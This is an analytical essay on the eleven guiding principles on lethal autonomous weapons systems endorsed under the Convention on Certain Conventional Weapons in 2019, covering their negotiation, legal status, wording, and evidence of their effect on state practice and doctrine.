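# The 2019 guiding principles on autonomous weapons: what a non-binding text changed

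## What are the eleven guiding principles, and how were they agreed?

The guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems are eleven short paragraphs, lettered (a) to (k). The High Contracting Parties (member states) of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed them in Geneva in November 2019. The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. The principles restate some existing law, add recommendations about design and security, and create no new legal duties.

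A lethal autonomous weapons system is, broadly, a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. States dispute the exact wording of the definition and which weapons it covers. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), some delegations to that year's talks held that existing weapons fell outside the subject, while others thought that the weapons under discussion already existed. Delegates also debated whether to include close-in weapons systems, which automatically fire on incoming targets that meet preset criteria.

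International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to direct force at fighters and military objects, not civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take precautions to limit that harm, such as checking the target. A weapons review is a state's legal check of a new weapon before use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires every state that has joined the protocol to carry out its own reviews. *Convergence?* (Kayser and Beck, 2019), a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes Austria's complaint that without a specific international rule, states would probably reach different verdicts.

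Without their diplomatic phrasing, the eleven paragraphs come to this:

- (a) International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, including lethal autonomous ones.
- (b) Humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
- (c) The interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law; its form depends on the weapon and the setting.
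- (d) States must ensure accountability for these weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command.
- (e) States must determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances.
- (f) States that develop or buy such weapons should consider physical security, hacking, terrorist acquisition and proliferation.
- (g) Designers, testers and users should assess risks and reduce them.
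- (h) States should consider how the technology could help them to uphold the law.
- (i) Policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology, that is, treat it as if it were human.
- (j) Talks and policies under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses.
- (k) The CCW offers an appropriate framework for the subject.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework for separate protocols, each of which covers one kind of weapon or hazard and binds only the states that join it. In 2019, for example, some CCW members had still not joined Protocol III, which covers incendiary weapons. The United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019), the French text of the report on that November's meeting, records that the parties invited those states to join as soon as possible. States can also add protocols, as they did in 1995 for blinding laser weapons, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could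 take the form of a new protocol.

The parties decide by consensus, and in CCW practice a proposal fails if a single party objects. Ray Acheson, a disarmament campaigner with the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, calls this "consensus-as-unanimity". Acheson's *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* (2019) gives an example from the same November meeting. Most delegations that spoke about incendiary weapons condemned them or voiced concern, and many wanted a dedicated discussion or a stronger protocol. Two countries publicly opposed this, and the subject stayed off the next year's agenda.

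A lone objector can also use the rule to bargain. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's review of the 2019 talks, describes a dispute over how long the experts should meet in 2020 and 2021. Almost all states wanted 30 days over the two years. Russia alone held out for 20, citing the convention's poor finances. The states settled on ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021. The same pressure affects every sentence of a draft, because the final text has to be one that the most reluctant government can accept.

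The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted the principles. The GGE is "open-ended", which means that every CCW party may take part, as may observer states, international organisations and campaign groups. It can only make recommendations. The principles, like everything in its reports, needed consensus first in the GGE and then at a meeting of the High Contracting Parties.

### From informal talks to eleven paragraphs

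In November 2013 the CCW parties decided to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. It took place in 2014, and two more followed. In December 2016 the convention's Fifth Review Conference, a larger meeting that states hold every few years, established the GGE, which began work in 2017. Its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin say this phrase was deliberately vague because, after three years of talks, states still differed widely on what the problem was and what sort of policy might address it.

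The first version of the principles appeared in 2018. The GGE met for ten days that year, in April and August, under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India. The delegations adopted by consensus a report that listed ten "possible guiding principles" in a chapter on "emerging commonalities". The list collected points on which delegations had converged over the years. A state that acted in line with one of them after 2018 may well have held the same view before, so its actions alone don't show that the principles influenced it.

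Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia chaired the 2019 session. The group had only seven formal days, five in March and two in August, and he added three days of informal meetings. According to his summary of the year, an addendum to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), he drafted the year's conclusions for the May meeting as sub-points under each existing principle. For the June meeting, he proposed discussing some of them as new principles. The group added just one, on human–machine interaction, and left its other points of agreement in the body of the report.

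The new paragraph became (c), so (c) to (j) in the 2018 list are (d) to (k) in the final text. It dealt with the question that had come to dominate the talks, which was how large a part people must play when a weapon uses force. Most states called this "human control". The United States preferred "human judgement", a term from its own defence department's directive, and Australia also objected that "control" could mean contradictory things. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at the American delegation's insistence, despite criticism from Brazil and Costa Rica, among others. Both sides could use the term "human–machine interaction", largely because it left open how much control a person must have.

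The group also dropped the word "possible" from the title and recommended that the High Contracting Parties endorse all eleven paragraphs. In August it could not fully agree on its mandate for the next two years. The draft referred to the "clarification" and "consideration" of a framework for autonomous weapons, with "development" still in brackets. Most states wanted to include that word, but Russia argued that the GGE had no right to alter its own mandate before the 2021 Review Conference.

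The parties took up these unresolved points in Geneva from 13 to 15 November 2019. According to Acheson, delegates negotiated the final report behind closed doors, without interpreters or civil society, which was unprecedented for the CCW. The parties kept the word "development" in the text, endorsed the eleven principles, attached them to their report as Annex III, and told the GGE that it could develop them further.

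### What the main groups of states wanted

The disagreement in 2018 and 2019 was mostly about what form the outcome should take. A large group of states wanted a treaty, and in August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, lists thirty states that had called for a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons by October 2019. Most were in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia, but the list also includes Austria and the Holy See. China is listed too, although it wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development or production.

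France and Germany led a second group, which favoured a political declaration, meaning a joint statement of commitments without legal force. Germany described it to the GGE in March 2019 as "middle ground". Reuters (2019) reported that same month that the German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, was pushing for a non-binding declaration because a global ban faced opposition. Supporters of a declaration disagreed about whether it should lead to a treaty. Ireland and Belgium were open to a legal instrument as well. France called treaty negotiations "premature and counterproductive", and Estonia was not convinced that a new treaty was needed.

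The United States, Russia, Israel and Australia held that existing humanitarian law made further legal measures unnecessary. Wareham and Kantack record that in November 2019 the United States and Russia opposed political measures too. Some smaller proposals did not follow these divisions. Argentina wanted better weapons reviews and more exchange of information about them, and Portugal suggested compiling existing law and good practice, as the 2008 Montreux Document does for private military companies.

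The states that wanted a treaty accepted the same eleven principles as its opponents because refusing would have gained them nothing, since the opponents could block a treaty with or without the principles. They also gave up little by accepting. The delegations had agreed in 2018 that the various options were "not necessarily mutually exclusive", so a state could endorse the principles and still demand negotiations, as several did. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019) reproduces statements from October 2019 in which the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, welcomed the GGE's report while pressing for a binding instrument. Egypt, speaking of new military technologies in general, described non-binding norms as "interim steps". Brazil was openly disappointed that the report contained no clear mandate to negotiate.

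France, Germany and their partners had the most obvious reason to agree. They had already proposed basing their declaration on the ten principles of 2018, and universal endorsement would strengthen that basis.

States that opposed a new instrument could accept the text because it did not create one. Paragraphs (a) and (e) repeat law that these governments already said was sufficient, and (h) reflects an argument the United States had made in the talks, that autonomy in weapons might improve compliance with the law. The United States urged the other parties to endorse the GGE's recommendations. Russia was less enthusiastic, telling the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2019 that it was sceptical about adopting "any decisions" on the subject because no working models of such weapons existed. But it supported further discussion in the GGE, and it could not easily object to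 a text that committed it to little more than that, in a forum where it could veto the result.

### The legal status of the text

States become bound by a protocol when they formally consent to it, usually by ratification, but they do not sign or ratify an annex to a meeting report. The parties "endorsed" the principles, which expressed political approval. The annex sets no deadline, does not require states to report, and has no procedure for dealing with a state that ignores it.

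The opening sentences weaken it further. The parties affirmed the eleven paragraphs "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", a standard legal formula which means that a state can accept the words now without giving up any position later. Austria could keep asking for a treaty, and the United States could keep saying that none was needed, without contradicting the annex. A delegation could also depart from the principles later, for example by proposing different language on accountability, without breaking a promise.

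The first sentence of the text addresses the GGE, setting out what should guide "the continued work of the Group". Richard Moyes emphasises this in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), a paragraph-by-paragraph analysis from Article 36, a British non-profit named after the rule on weapons reviews. He reads the principles as instructions for further talks, "not an end in themselves". He is right about the opening, but several of the paragraphs plainly concern what states should do when they design, buy and use weapons, whatever the GGE does next.

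Some of those paragraphs mention duties that are binding under other law. For example, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to review their new weapons, regardless of paragraph (e).

The German government described the result in grander terms. In a press release on the day of the decision, *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019), the German Federal Foreign Office called the principles the "first politically binding regulations" on these weapons, and Maas spoke of a consensus on "red lines". A politically binding promise is normally one that governments expect one another to keep although no court could enforce it. The annex is weak even by that standard, since it reserves every state's position on what comes next. It also draws no red line, since it names no weapon or practice that states agree to give up. By April 2020, in *Forum on Lethal Autonomous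 Weapons Systems* (2020), the ministry had shortened the description to "binding guiding principles", which is wrong as a statement of law.

### The Alliance for Multilateralism declaration

Germany's enthusiasm dates back to 2017–2018, when it began working with France on a political declaration. The consensus rule made one unlikely inside the CCW, so the two governments turned to the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal grouping of countries that support international cooperation under law, which their foreign ministers had launched in April 2019. At the Alliance's meeting in New York on 26 September 2019, during the United Nations General Assembly, ministers signed a declaration on lethal autonomous weapons with the eleven principles attached. This was a month after the GGE finished its work and seven weeks before the CCW parties endorsed it.

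It is unclear how many signed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted at least 16 foreign ministers besides the French and German ones. Wareham and Kantack, writing for the same campaign a few months later, mention "dozens" of countries. The German figure of more than 50 ministers is for those who attended the meeting.

The declaration of the Alliance for Multilateralism consists of four new paragraphs followed by the principles. In the new paragraphs, the signatories call on states to keep the production, use and transfer of future autonomous weapons under international law and state control, and to help the GGE develop an "effective and comprehensive" framework. Most significantly, they encourage states to promote the "worldwide application" of the principles and to work on their "further elaboration and expansion". The CCW text has no equivalent to the call for worldwide application.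 By including it, the signatories treated the principles as something for governments everywhere to put into practice, as well as a guide for talks in Geneva.

The principles hardly changed. Paragraph (c) differs by a few words from the version that the CCW parties endorsed, and it keeps the "without prejudice" sentence, so the ministers accepted that reservation too. Moyes was unimpressed. He wrote that putting the principles in a new declaration allowed France and Germany to argue that they had kept their earlier promise to work for a political declaration, while the content stayed the same. Campaigners for a ban treated the declaration as a stage on the way to a treaty. In Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots ban treaty only credible solution* (2019), Mary Wareham called it "yet another step down the path" to an inevitable treaty and told the ministers to open negotiations if they were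 serious.

Germany also claimed some credit for the text itself. Its Foreign Office said in November that the principles contained many of the proposals from the Franco-German draft declaration of 2018. The two texts may well overlap a great deal, but the 2018 list gathered points that many delegations already shared, so overlap alone cannot show how much of the 2019 text came from France and Germany.

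## What does each principle ask of a state, and what would count as an effect?

Of the eleven guiding principles, only (e), on weapons reviews, mentions states. The other ten are statements that something is true, or that it must or should happen, and they don't name who has to act. For example, responsibility "must be retained" and the risk of proliferation "should be considered". The obvious candidate is usually the government that develops, buys or uses the weapon, but the omission makes it hard to tell when a government has failed to follow a principle.

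Diplomats generally use "must" for duties and "should" for recommendations. The parties used "must" in paragraphs (b), (d) and (e). In (d) and (e) they used it with international law that already applied, so they used "must" without pointing to an existing rule only in (b).

### What the wording requires

Paragraphs (a) and (e) restate existing law. Under (a), international humanitarian law "continues to apply fully" to all weapons systems, so a government complies by doing what the law already required. It would have to change its position only if it had argued that autonomous weapons fell outside the law, and Richard Moyes, in his commentary for the non-profit Article 36, points out that no state in the CCW talks had argued this. According to the chair's summary of the 2019 talks (United Nations, 2019), some delegations expected the technology to create uncertainties for humanitarian law,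 while others thought that current law could deal with it. Paragraph (a) does not settle this disagreement, so both groups could accept it.

Under (e), a "determination must be made" whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Nearly all of this wording comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The main difference is that the protocol obliges each state party to make the determination, whereas (e) does not specify who must make it. A state that already reviews its new weapons need not change anything. For a state outside the protocol, the effect depends largely on the opening phrase, "In accordance with States' obligations under international law". Moyes thinks this phrase ties the principle to the treaty and so avoids suggesting that the whole duty is customary law, which would bind states whether or not they had joined.

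Paragraphs (b), (c) and (d) state a position on responsibility. To comply with (b), a government must keep people responsible for decisions to use weapons, so it can't use the excuse that the machine decided. But (b) doesn't specify which people, or how soon before the attack they must make their decision. One view in the 2019 talks was that human judgement must be close in time to the attack, but the parties did not include that in the principle. A commander who releases a weapon to search an area for several hours could therefore satisfy (b) as easily as one who approves each target.

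The word "responsibility" is also ambiguous. Human Rights Watch (2019) complained that in the 2018 version it sometimes meant legal responsibility and sometimes what delegates had been calling human control. A court can hold a commander legally responsible long after an attack, but control has to exist before or during it. A state that punishes commanders for bad outcomes but gives them little means of preventing those outcomes has met only the first meaning.

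Under (c), human–machine interaction "should ensure" that the use of a weapon complies with international law. In deciding how much interaction is enough, states should consider "a range of factors", including the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. A navy would be out of line with (c) if it applied the same procedure to a ship's defensive gun in the open sea and an armed drone over a town without weighing the difference, but not if it weighed the difference and still chose the same procedure. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the delegations could agree that interaction takes various forms at various stages, but not on the type and degree of control that each stage requires.

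Under principle (d), accountability "must be ensured", including by operating these weapons within a "responsible chain of human command and control". "Control" appears here despite the American objection to "human control". The military term "command and control" refers to the hierarchy through which orders pass, and implies little about an operator's control over a particular weapon. A state would have to put every autonomous weapon under a commander, as regular armed forces do with their other equipment.

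Paragraphs (f) and (g) deal with design and acquisition. Under (f), when states develop or acquire weapons, physical security, safeguards against hacking, and the risks of proliferation and acquisition by terrorist groups "should be considered". Nearly any documented procurement process would satisfy this, since a ministry can consider a risk and then accept it. The paragraph does not mention states that sell weapons, which is odd given that it covers proliferation.

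The next paragraph, (g), is more demanding, since under it assessing and reducing risks "should be part of" every stage from design to use in the field. This requires a procedure, which an outsider could in principle find in a manual or a contract. A state that buys software for its weapons without formally assessing the risks would have to start doing so. Paragraph (g) leaves the state to decide how much risk is acceptable and who makes that judgment.

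Paragraphs (h) to (k) are mainly about the talks. Paragraph (h) says "consideration should be given" to using the technology to uphold the law. A government could act on that by funding research, but the paragraph's main use was to secure a place in the discussion for the American argument that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians. Paragraph (i) says that delegates who draft policy should not write about machines as if they were people, and (j) says that their policies should not "hamper" peaceful technology. Paragraph (k) says the CCW "offers an appropriate framework". Moyes noticed that the parties wrote "an" and not "the", which left them free to take the subject to another forum as well. A government can comply with (i), (j) and (k) through the conduct of its diplomats alone.

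### What the text leaves out

The principles do not define the weapons they are about, although states tried to agree on a definition. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe how, in 2019, India wanted to make the capacity to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, a key characteristic, but Costa Rica and Peru found this too restrictive. At a late-night session that August, Russia repeatedly denied that autonomy was a key characteristic, because many existing weapons already have some autonomy. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with a working description, though the group agreed on it only provisionally.

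Without an agreed definition of "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", a government can endorse the principles and maintain that none of its weapons falls under them. This matters a good deal for (c) and (f), which apply only to weapons based on those technologies, and less for (a), (b), (e) and (g), which cover weapons in general.

The principles also contain no prohibition, and Human Rights Watch made a related complaint about the 2018 list. The principles refer to "crafting potential policy measures", but they are not themselves measures that would address the dangers they imply. The opening sentence includes ethics as something that should guide the GGE, but none of the eleven paragraphs mentions it, although Austria, Brazil and Mexico had argued that moral as well as legal considerations should determine the human role.

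Because the principles have no reporting duty, deadline or review date, no body collects information on what governments have done, and states don't have to review whether the principles worked at any meeting. The nearest substitute came in 2020, when the GGE's new chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, invited states to submit voluntary commentaries on how they were putting the principles into practice. Governments chose what to include. Canada (2022), for example, offered its commentary "without prejudice" to its position in future discussions. Anyone who wants to know what changed has to piece it together from manuals, procurement rules, speeches and later drafts.

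### Is a restatement worth having?

Moyes thinks that easy agreement does damage, which is a stronger objection than that the text is thin. Because nobody disputes that humanitarian law applies, delegations like to repeat it. This becomes a "comfortable mantra" and takes up time they could spend on harder questions, such as where humanitarian law stops and human rights law begins. The principles never mention human rights law, which governs the use of weapons outside armed conflict, for instance by the police.

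He is less critical of the paragraphs on responsibility. He sees some use in the statement in (b) that accountability cannot pass to machines, because opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that a machine cannot apply the rule of proportionality, when the rule was only ever addressed to people. For the same reason he calls (i) "probably a useful reminder". He thinks (c) is a useful addition because it connects human–machine interaction with legal compliance, but only as a "placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". He finds some merit in (d) because it implies that a gap in accountability would come from bad management, not from the technology.

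Moyes thinks paragraphs (b) and (d) leave out a more careful version of the worry about accountability. Suppose an army authorises a system to operate so freely that the commander cannot foresee what it will hit. The commander is formally accountable, because someone in the chain of command always is, but it would be unreasonable to call that person responsible for the result. Moyes fears that armed forces could drift into this arrangement as they get used to the technology, and they could still claim to comply with both paragraphs.

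He is most positive about (g), which he sees as perhaps the only principle that "opens up some productive space". In it, states accepted a general commitment to assess risks that isn't tied to a particular treaty. They could read it to include unpredictable behaviour, or harm that builds up over many attacks. Such cumulative harm tends to be missed under humanitarian law because attacks are judged one at a time. He writes that (e) "does not add anything of value".

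The American government took a very different view. The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describe the eleven paragraphs as a "cohesive framework" that can guide states, as well as the GGE, in developing and using the technology. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, gives only a narrower purpose, "to guide the work of the Group". In a statement to the GGE that September, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the American delegation called principle (a) a "foundational premise" and argued that working out how humanitarian law applies was critical to implementing (b), (c), (d), (e) and (h). On this view, agreeing on an obvious statement is useful because delegations can then argue about the details. The American opening statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), did this by proposing new conclusions on legal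 requirements and on state and individual responsibility, "building on the consensus language" of the principles.

The United States opposed a new treaty, so it had an interest in presenting existing law as a sound foundation. Praise from critics is more convincing. Human Rights Watch (2020) repeated that the principles were not an end in themselves, but acknowledged that commenting on them had led to more substantive discussions, in which the term "human control" was widely used. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2019), had also welcomed the addition of principle (c).

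There is also some evidence that the principles organised the GGE's work. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that the principles prompted all five items on the 2019 agenda, and the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes them as the basis of the group's work in 2020. A non-binding text can also acquire legal force later. HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, noted that an instrument drafted by the GGE, possibly a binding one, might incorporate by reference some of the principles that states have issued on military AI.

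Moyes is right about what (a) and (e) add to the law. The defenders have a good case that the principles were useful to diplomats, but all of their evidence comes from Geneva and doesn't show whether any armed force bought, tested or used a weapon differently.

### How non-binding norms can work

Lawyers call texts of this kind soft law. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts a definition by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in which hardness varies by degree along three dimensions. Obligation is whether the rule binds. Precision is how exactly it specifies the conduct it requires. Delegation is whether states have given a third party, such as a court, the authority to interpret or enforce it. A vaguely worded treaty is binding but soft in precision. The guiding principles are soft on all three dimensions, except that (e) is fairly precise because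 its wording comes from a treaty.

States have good reasons to choose soft law, and several apply here. It takes less effort to negotiate than a treaty, intrudes less on sovereignty and is easier to adjust as governments learn about an uncertain technology. Its advocates also claim that states will promise more when they need not worry about enforcement. The CCW parties did not use that freedom to promise more in 2019, probably in large part because the consensus rule applied to a non-binding text as much as to a treaty.

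Scholars disagree about how such a text could affect what states do, and Shaffer and Pollack sort them into schools. Legal positivists, who regard only binding rules as law, value soft law at most as a step towards a treaty. Rationalists take a state's interests as given and look at incentives and information. For example, a defence ministry might adopt a principle's wording because its allies use it and a shared vocabulary makes joint operations easier. Constructivists think persuasion and habit can change the interests themselves. Officers, for instance, might come to believe that a professional army keeps a person answerable for every weapon, and go on believing it when it is inconvenient. Shaffer and Pollack themselves warn that states also promote soft law to undermine rules they dislike, which is relevant to whether the principles helped or delayed a treaty.

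The best-known constructivist account, Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), describes a norm's life cycle in three stages. First, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong convictions about proper conduct, persuade some governments to adopt a new standard. Once enough have done so, others follow quickly, out of a desire for legitimacy, conformity or esteem. Finally, the standard becomes so familiar that nobody debates it. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point between the first and second stages at roughly one third of the world's states. The number of states supporting a ban on anti-personnel landmines reached 60, about that share, in May 1997, and more than 120 states signed the Ottawa treaty that December.

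Which states adopt a norm also matters. A state is "critical" if the norm's purpose would be defeated without it. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A norm can spread without unanimous support, as the ban did without the United States.

When all the parties endorsed the guiding principles, including the United States, Russia and other critical states, the principles had enough supporters to pass Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, but not the persuasion that their theory assumes. In the landmine case, governments gave something up, and each new supporter was evidence that persuasion had worked. In Geneva, the delegations chose words that nobody needed persuading to accept. Finnemore and Sikkink also expect a norm to gain strength when institutions clarify what it is and what would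 violate it, and the 2019 text does neither very well.

Finnemore and Sikkink's account offers a practical way to look for a norm's influence, which is to examine how people justify what they do. When the United States explained why it needed to keep landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised the emerging norm against them, because without that norm it would have had nothing to explain. The same reasoning applies to a general who defends a new weapon by describing the human role in its use. Finnemore and Sikkink treat whether a norm also changed behaviour as a separate question.

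### The depth problem

Suppose that a survey found every CCW party in full compliance with the guiding principles. This would sound impressive and might mean very little.

In the 1980s and 1990s, a group of scholars observed that states comply with most of their treaties, even though hardly anyone enforces them. They concluded that compliance was mostly a management problem, which governments could solve with clearer rules, technical help and more openness. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but disputed this explanation. States choose which treaties to make and rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only show that they chose easy rules.

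They illustrate the point with a story about a school board member. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where budget cuts have reduced rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that has made no cuts. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she has not checked how difficult the music was, and the orchestra with less rehearsal time may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

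Downs and his colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what a state would have done, so they suggest using either the situation when the states signed or a projection of the earlier trend as a rough substitute. Several famous arms control agreements look shallow by this standard. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second agreement, in 1979, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both governments could comply while carrying out much of what they had planned.

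Depth also affects how much enforcement an agreement needs. In a simple model, Downs and his colleagues imagine two countries that would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent without an agreement. If they agree to cut it by 5 per cent, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to stop either from cheating. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threat has to grow as well. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern suggests that when a text carries no penalties and states have a real incentive to break its commitments, only shallow commitments will hold.

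Unlike the guiding principles, most of the treaties in that analysis limit something countable, such as tariffs or missiles. Downs and his colleagues concede that their measure is crude, that some deep agreements have held without much enforcement, and that changes in ideas, technology and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement has. They object to drawing large conclusions from shallow agreements, not to the agreements themselves.

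With those qualifications, the idea applies well here. The depth of (d) is close to zero for any army with a chain of command. The depth of (g) is small for a country with a long tradition of safety engineering and larger for one that buys new systems in a hurry. It hardly makes sense to ask about the depth of (i) to (k) for armed forces. A count of complying states would not show these differences.

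### Four tests

Shaffer and Pollack cite a distinction by the legal scholar Kal Raustiala that helps here. Compliance means that behaviour matches a rule, for whatever reason. Effectiveness means that the rule caused the behaviour. A driver stuck in traffic complies with the speed limit, but the limit has no effect on him. Four questions help to tell the two apart when a government changes its doctrine, its purchases or its negotiating position:

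1. Did the change come after 2019?
2. Does the document cite the principles or copy their wording?
3. Do officials give the principles as a reason for the change?
4. Would another cause explain the change just as well?

Timing is the easiest kind of evidence to establish, but also the weakest. It can rule out an effect, since a 2019 text can't have influenced a 2012 directive. But a policy change after 2019 is weak evidence of an effect, because those years also brought rapid progress in AI and a war in Ukraine in which both sides used drones in enormous numbers. Many military policies would have changed even without the CCW. The GGE agreed on ten of the eleven paragraphs in August 2018, and only (c) was new in the final year, so a document written between that August and November 2019 could reflect the earlier list.

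Copied wording is better evidence of borrowing if it is distinctive. The statement in principle (b) that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" is unusual enough that a close match in a defence ministry's policy would suggest borrowing, while a reference to the chain of command would not. Even clear borrowing shows only an effect on a document, because a ministry can add a sentence to a policy paper without changing how it tests a weapon.

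How much a stated reason shows depends on what the official is justifying. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States counted the eleven principles among the GGE's "significant body of work". It did so to argue for keeping the subject in the GGE, not to explain any American weapons policy. If a minister told parliament that the army had added a testing stage because of principle (g), that would be much stronger evidence of an effect. But governments sometimes give flattering reasons for what they had already decided to do, so stated reasons are not enough on their own.

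The fourth is the hardest because it involves guessing what would have happened without the principles. The answer will often be mixed. For example, a war or a new technology may have led a government to write a policy, while the principles supplied some of the wording. In that case the principles had some effect, but they should not be credited with the policy itself.

The tests can also miss effects. Armed forces keep many of their procedures secret, and Finnemore and Sikkink observe that the most successful norms are hard to detect, because people who take a standard for granted stop mentioning it. The principles may therefore have influenced a state that fails the second and third tests. But a state they had not influenced would be just as silent, so silence is not evidence that they had an effect.

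### The tests applied to principle (e)

Principle (e) is a good test case because compliance with it should be common. A state that reviewed its new weapons for decades before 2019 and still does so complies fully but fails the first test, because its practice did not change. This is also true of some states outside Additional Protocol I. The United States never joined the protocol, but its military has carried out legal reviews under its own rules since the 1970s.

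Suppose a state creates or revises a review procedure in 2021. The timing fits, but the second test is unusually likely to mislead here because principle (e) nearly copies the 1977 protocol. If the new procedure refers to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, its drafters could have taken the phrase from either text, though the protocol is much more likely because military lawyers study it. Only an explicit reference to the guiding principles would help show that they were the source. The same phrase would be no better as evidence in a negotiating draft.

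The commentaries that governments wrote at Kārkliņš's invitation are the obvious source for officials' reasons. The American one covers all eleven principles, including (e). A statement that a government had started or changed its reviews because of what it endorsed in 2019 would count as evidence of an effect. A description of a review procedure is weaker evidence, because Kārkliņš had invited states to explain how they were putting the principles into practice. A government that already had a procedure would naturally describe it in response, so it can look like implementation even if it is older than the principle.

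A state's decision to start reviewing its weapons could also have causes other than the principles. The treaty duty explains why most states that review their weapons do so. It doesn't explain as well why a state that had ignored the duty for thirty years would begin in 2021, when the duty was no stronger than before. Something else must have prompted the decision, perhaps the purchase of a weapon that uses machine learning. A panel of scientists at the 2019 talks warned that such components are difficult to review, so a ministry's lawyers could well have decided by themselves that the old procedure was inadequate. Pressure from other governments might also have prompted it. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, the European Union and the Netherlands were calling in 2019 for more transparency about reviews and for states to share good practice, and Argentina had circulated a questionnaire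 on the subject. These efforts overlapped with the principles and involved some of the same diplomats, so their effects are difficult to separate.

A hypothetical case shows what would pass all four tests. A country joins the protocol in the 1980s but never reviews a weapon. In 2021 its defence minister signs an order that creates a review office and cites principle (e), and tells parliament that the country accepted the principle in Geneva and must now act on it. The country has bought no unusual weapons, and no ally has asked it to change its procedures. One such case would be better evidence of an effect than many states that kept reviewing their weapons as before.

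## Did the principles change military doctrine?

Military doctrine is official guidance on how armed forces operate. Defence ministries also issue directives and ethics policies, which matter just as much for autonomous weapons because they limit what the forces may build. If the guiding principles changed any of these documents, the commentaries that states wrote in 2020 are the obvious place to look for evidence.

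Jānis Kārkliņš, who chaired the GGE until that August, asked for commentaries on the "operationalization of the guiding principles at the national level", as quoted in the reply from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020). He wanted to learn what states' methods of implementation had in common, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany's online forum* (2020). The pandemic then made the written replies more important. The GGE met for only five days that year, partly online, and Russia stayed away.

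### What states reported in 2020

Counts of the replies differ. Laura Bruun, who reviewed the 2020 talks for SIPRI's yearbook, counts 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society groups. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) mentions 30 written submissions from states and the ICRC. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists commentaries from 24 individual states and a joint one from nine, which makes 31 states because Australia and Germany appear in both groups. The differences probably come from late papers and different ways of counting joint ones.

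On any of these counts, about three quarters or more of the convention's members sent no individual reply. Many of them, including India, belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which replied as a bloc. The invitation may have prompted some of the smaller states that did reply, such as Mauritius and Guatemala, to make their first detailed statements on the subject. That would be a real effect of the principles, but on diplomacy rather than military doctrine.

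Before the September meeting, Kārkliņš identified six recurring points in the replies. States agreed, for instance, that the principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle, and that states need national measures to ensure that forces can use these weapons lawfully. They also agreed that they had more work to do on how much human involvement the law requires. None of the six points, as Bruun lists them, is a practice that states had adopted because of the principles. If anything, the agreement that national measures are needed suggests that states had yet to implement the principles.

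States also disagreed about whether the principles were ready to be put into operation. Finland and France thought that governments could already do this at home, while the Non-Aligned Movement thought that the principles needed further work. Britain wanted more work in Geneva first. In a letter of January 2021, the Ministry of Defence (2021) proposed that states exchange good practice for each stage of a weapon's life, so that the GGE could provide "a clear framework for the operationalisation of its guiding principles". Since the ministry was still asking for this framework, it had probably not rewritten its doctrine to fit the principles.

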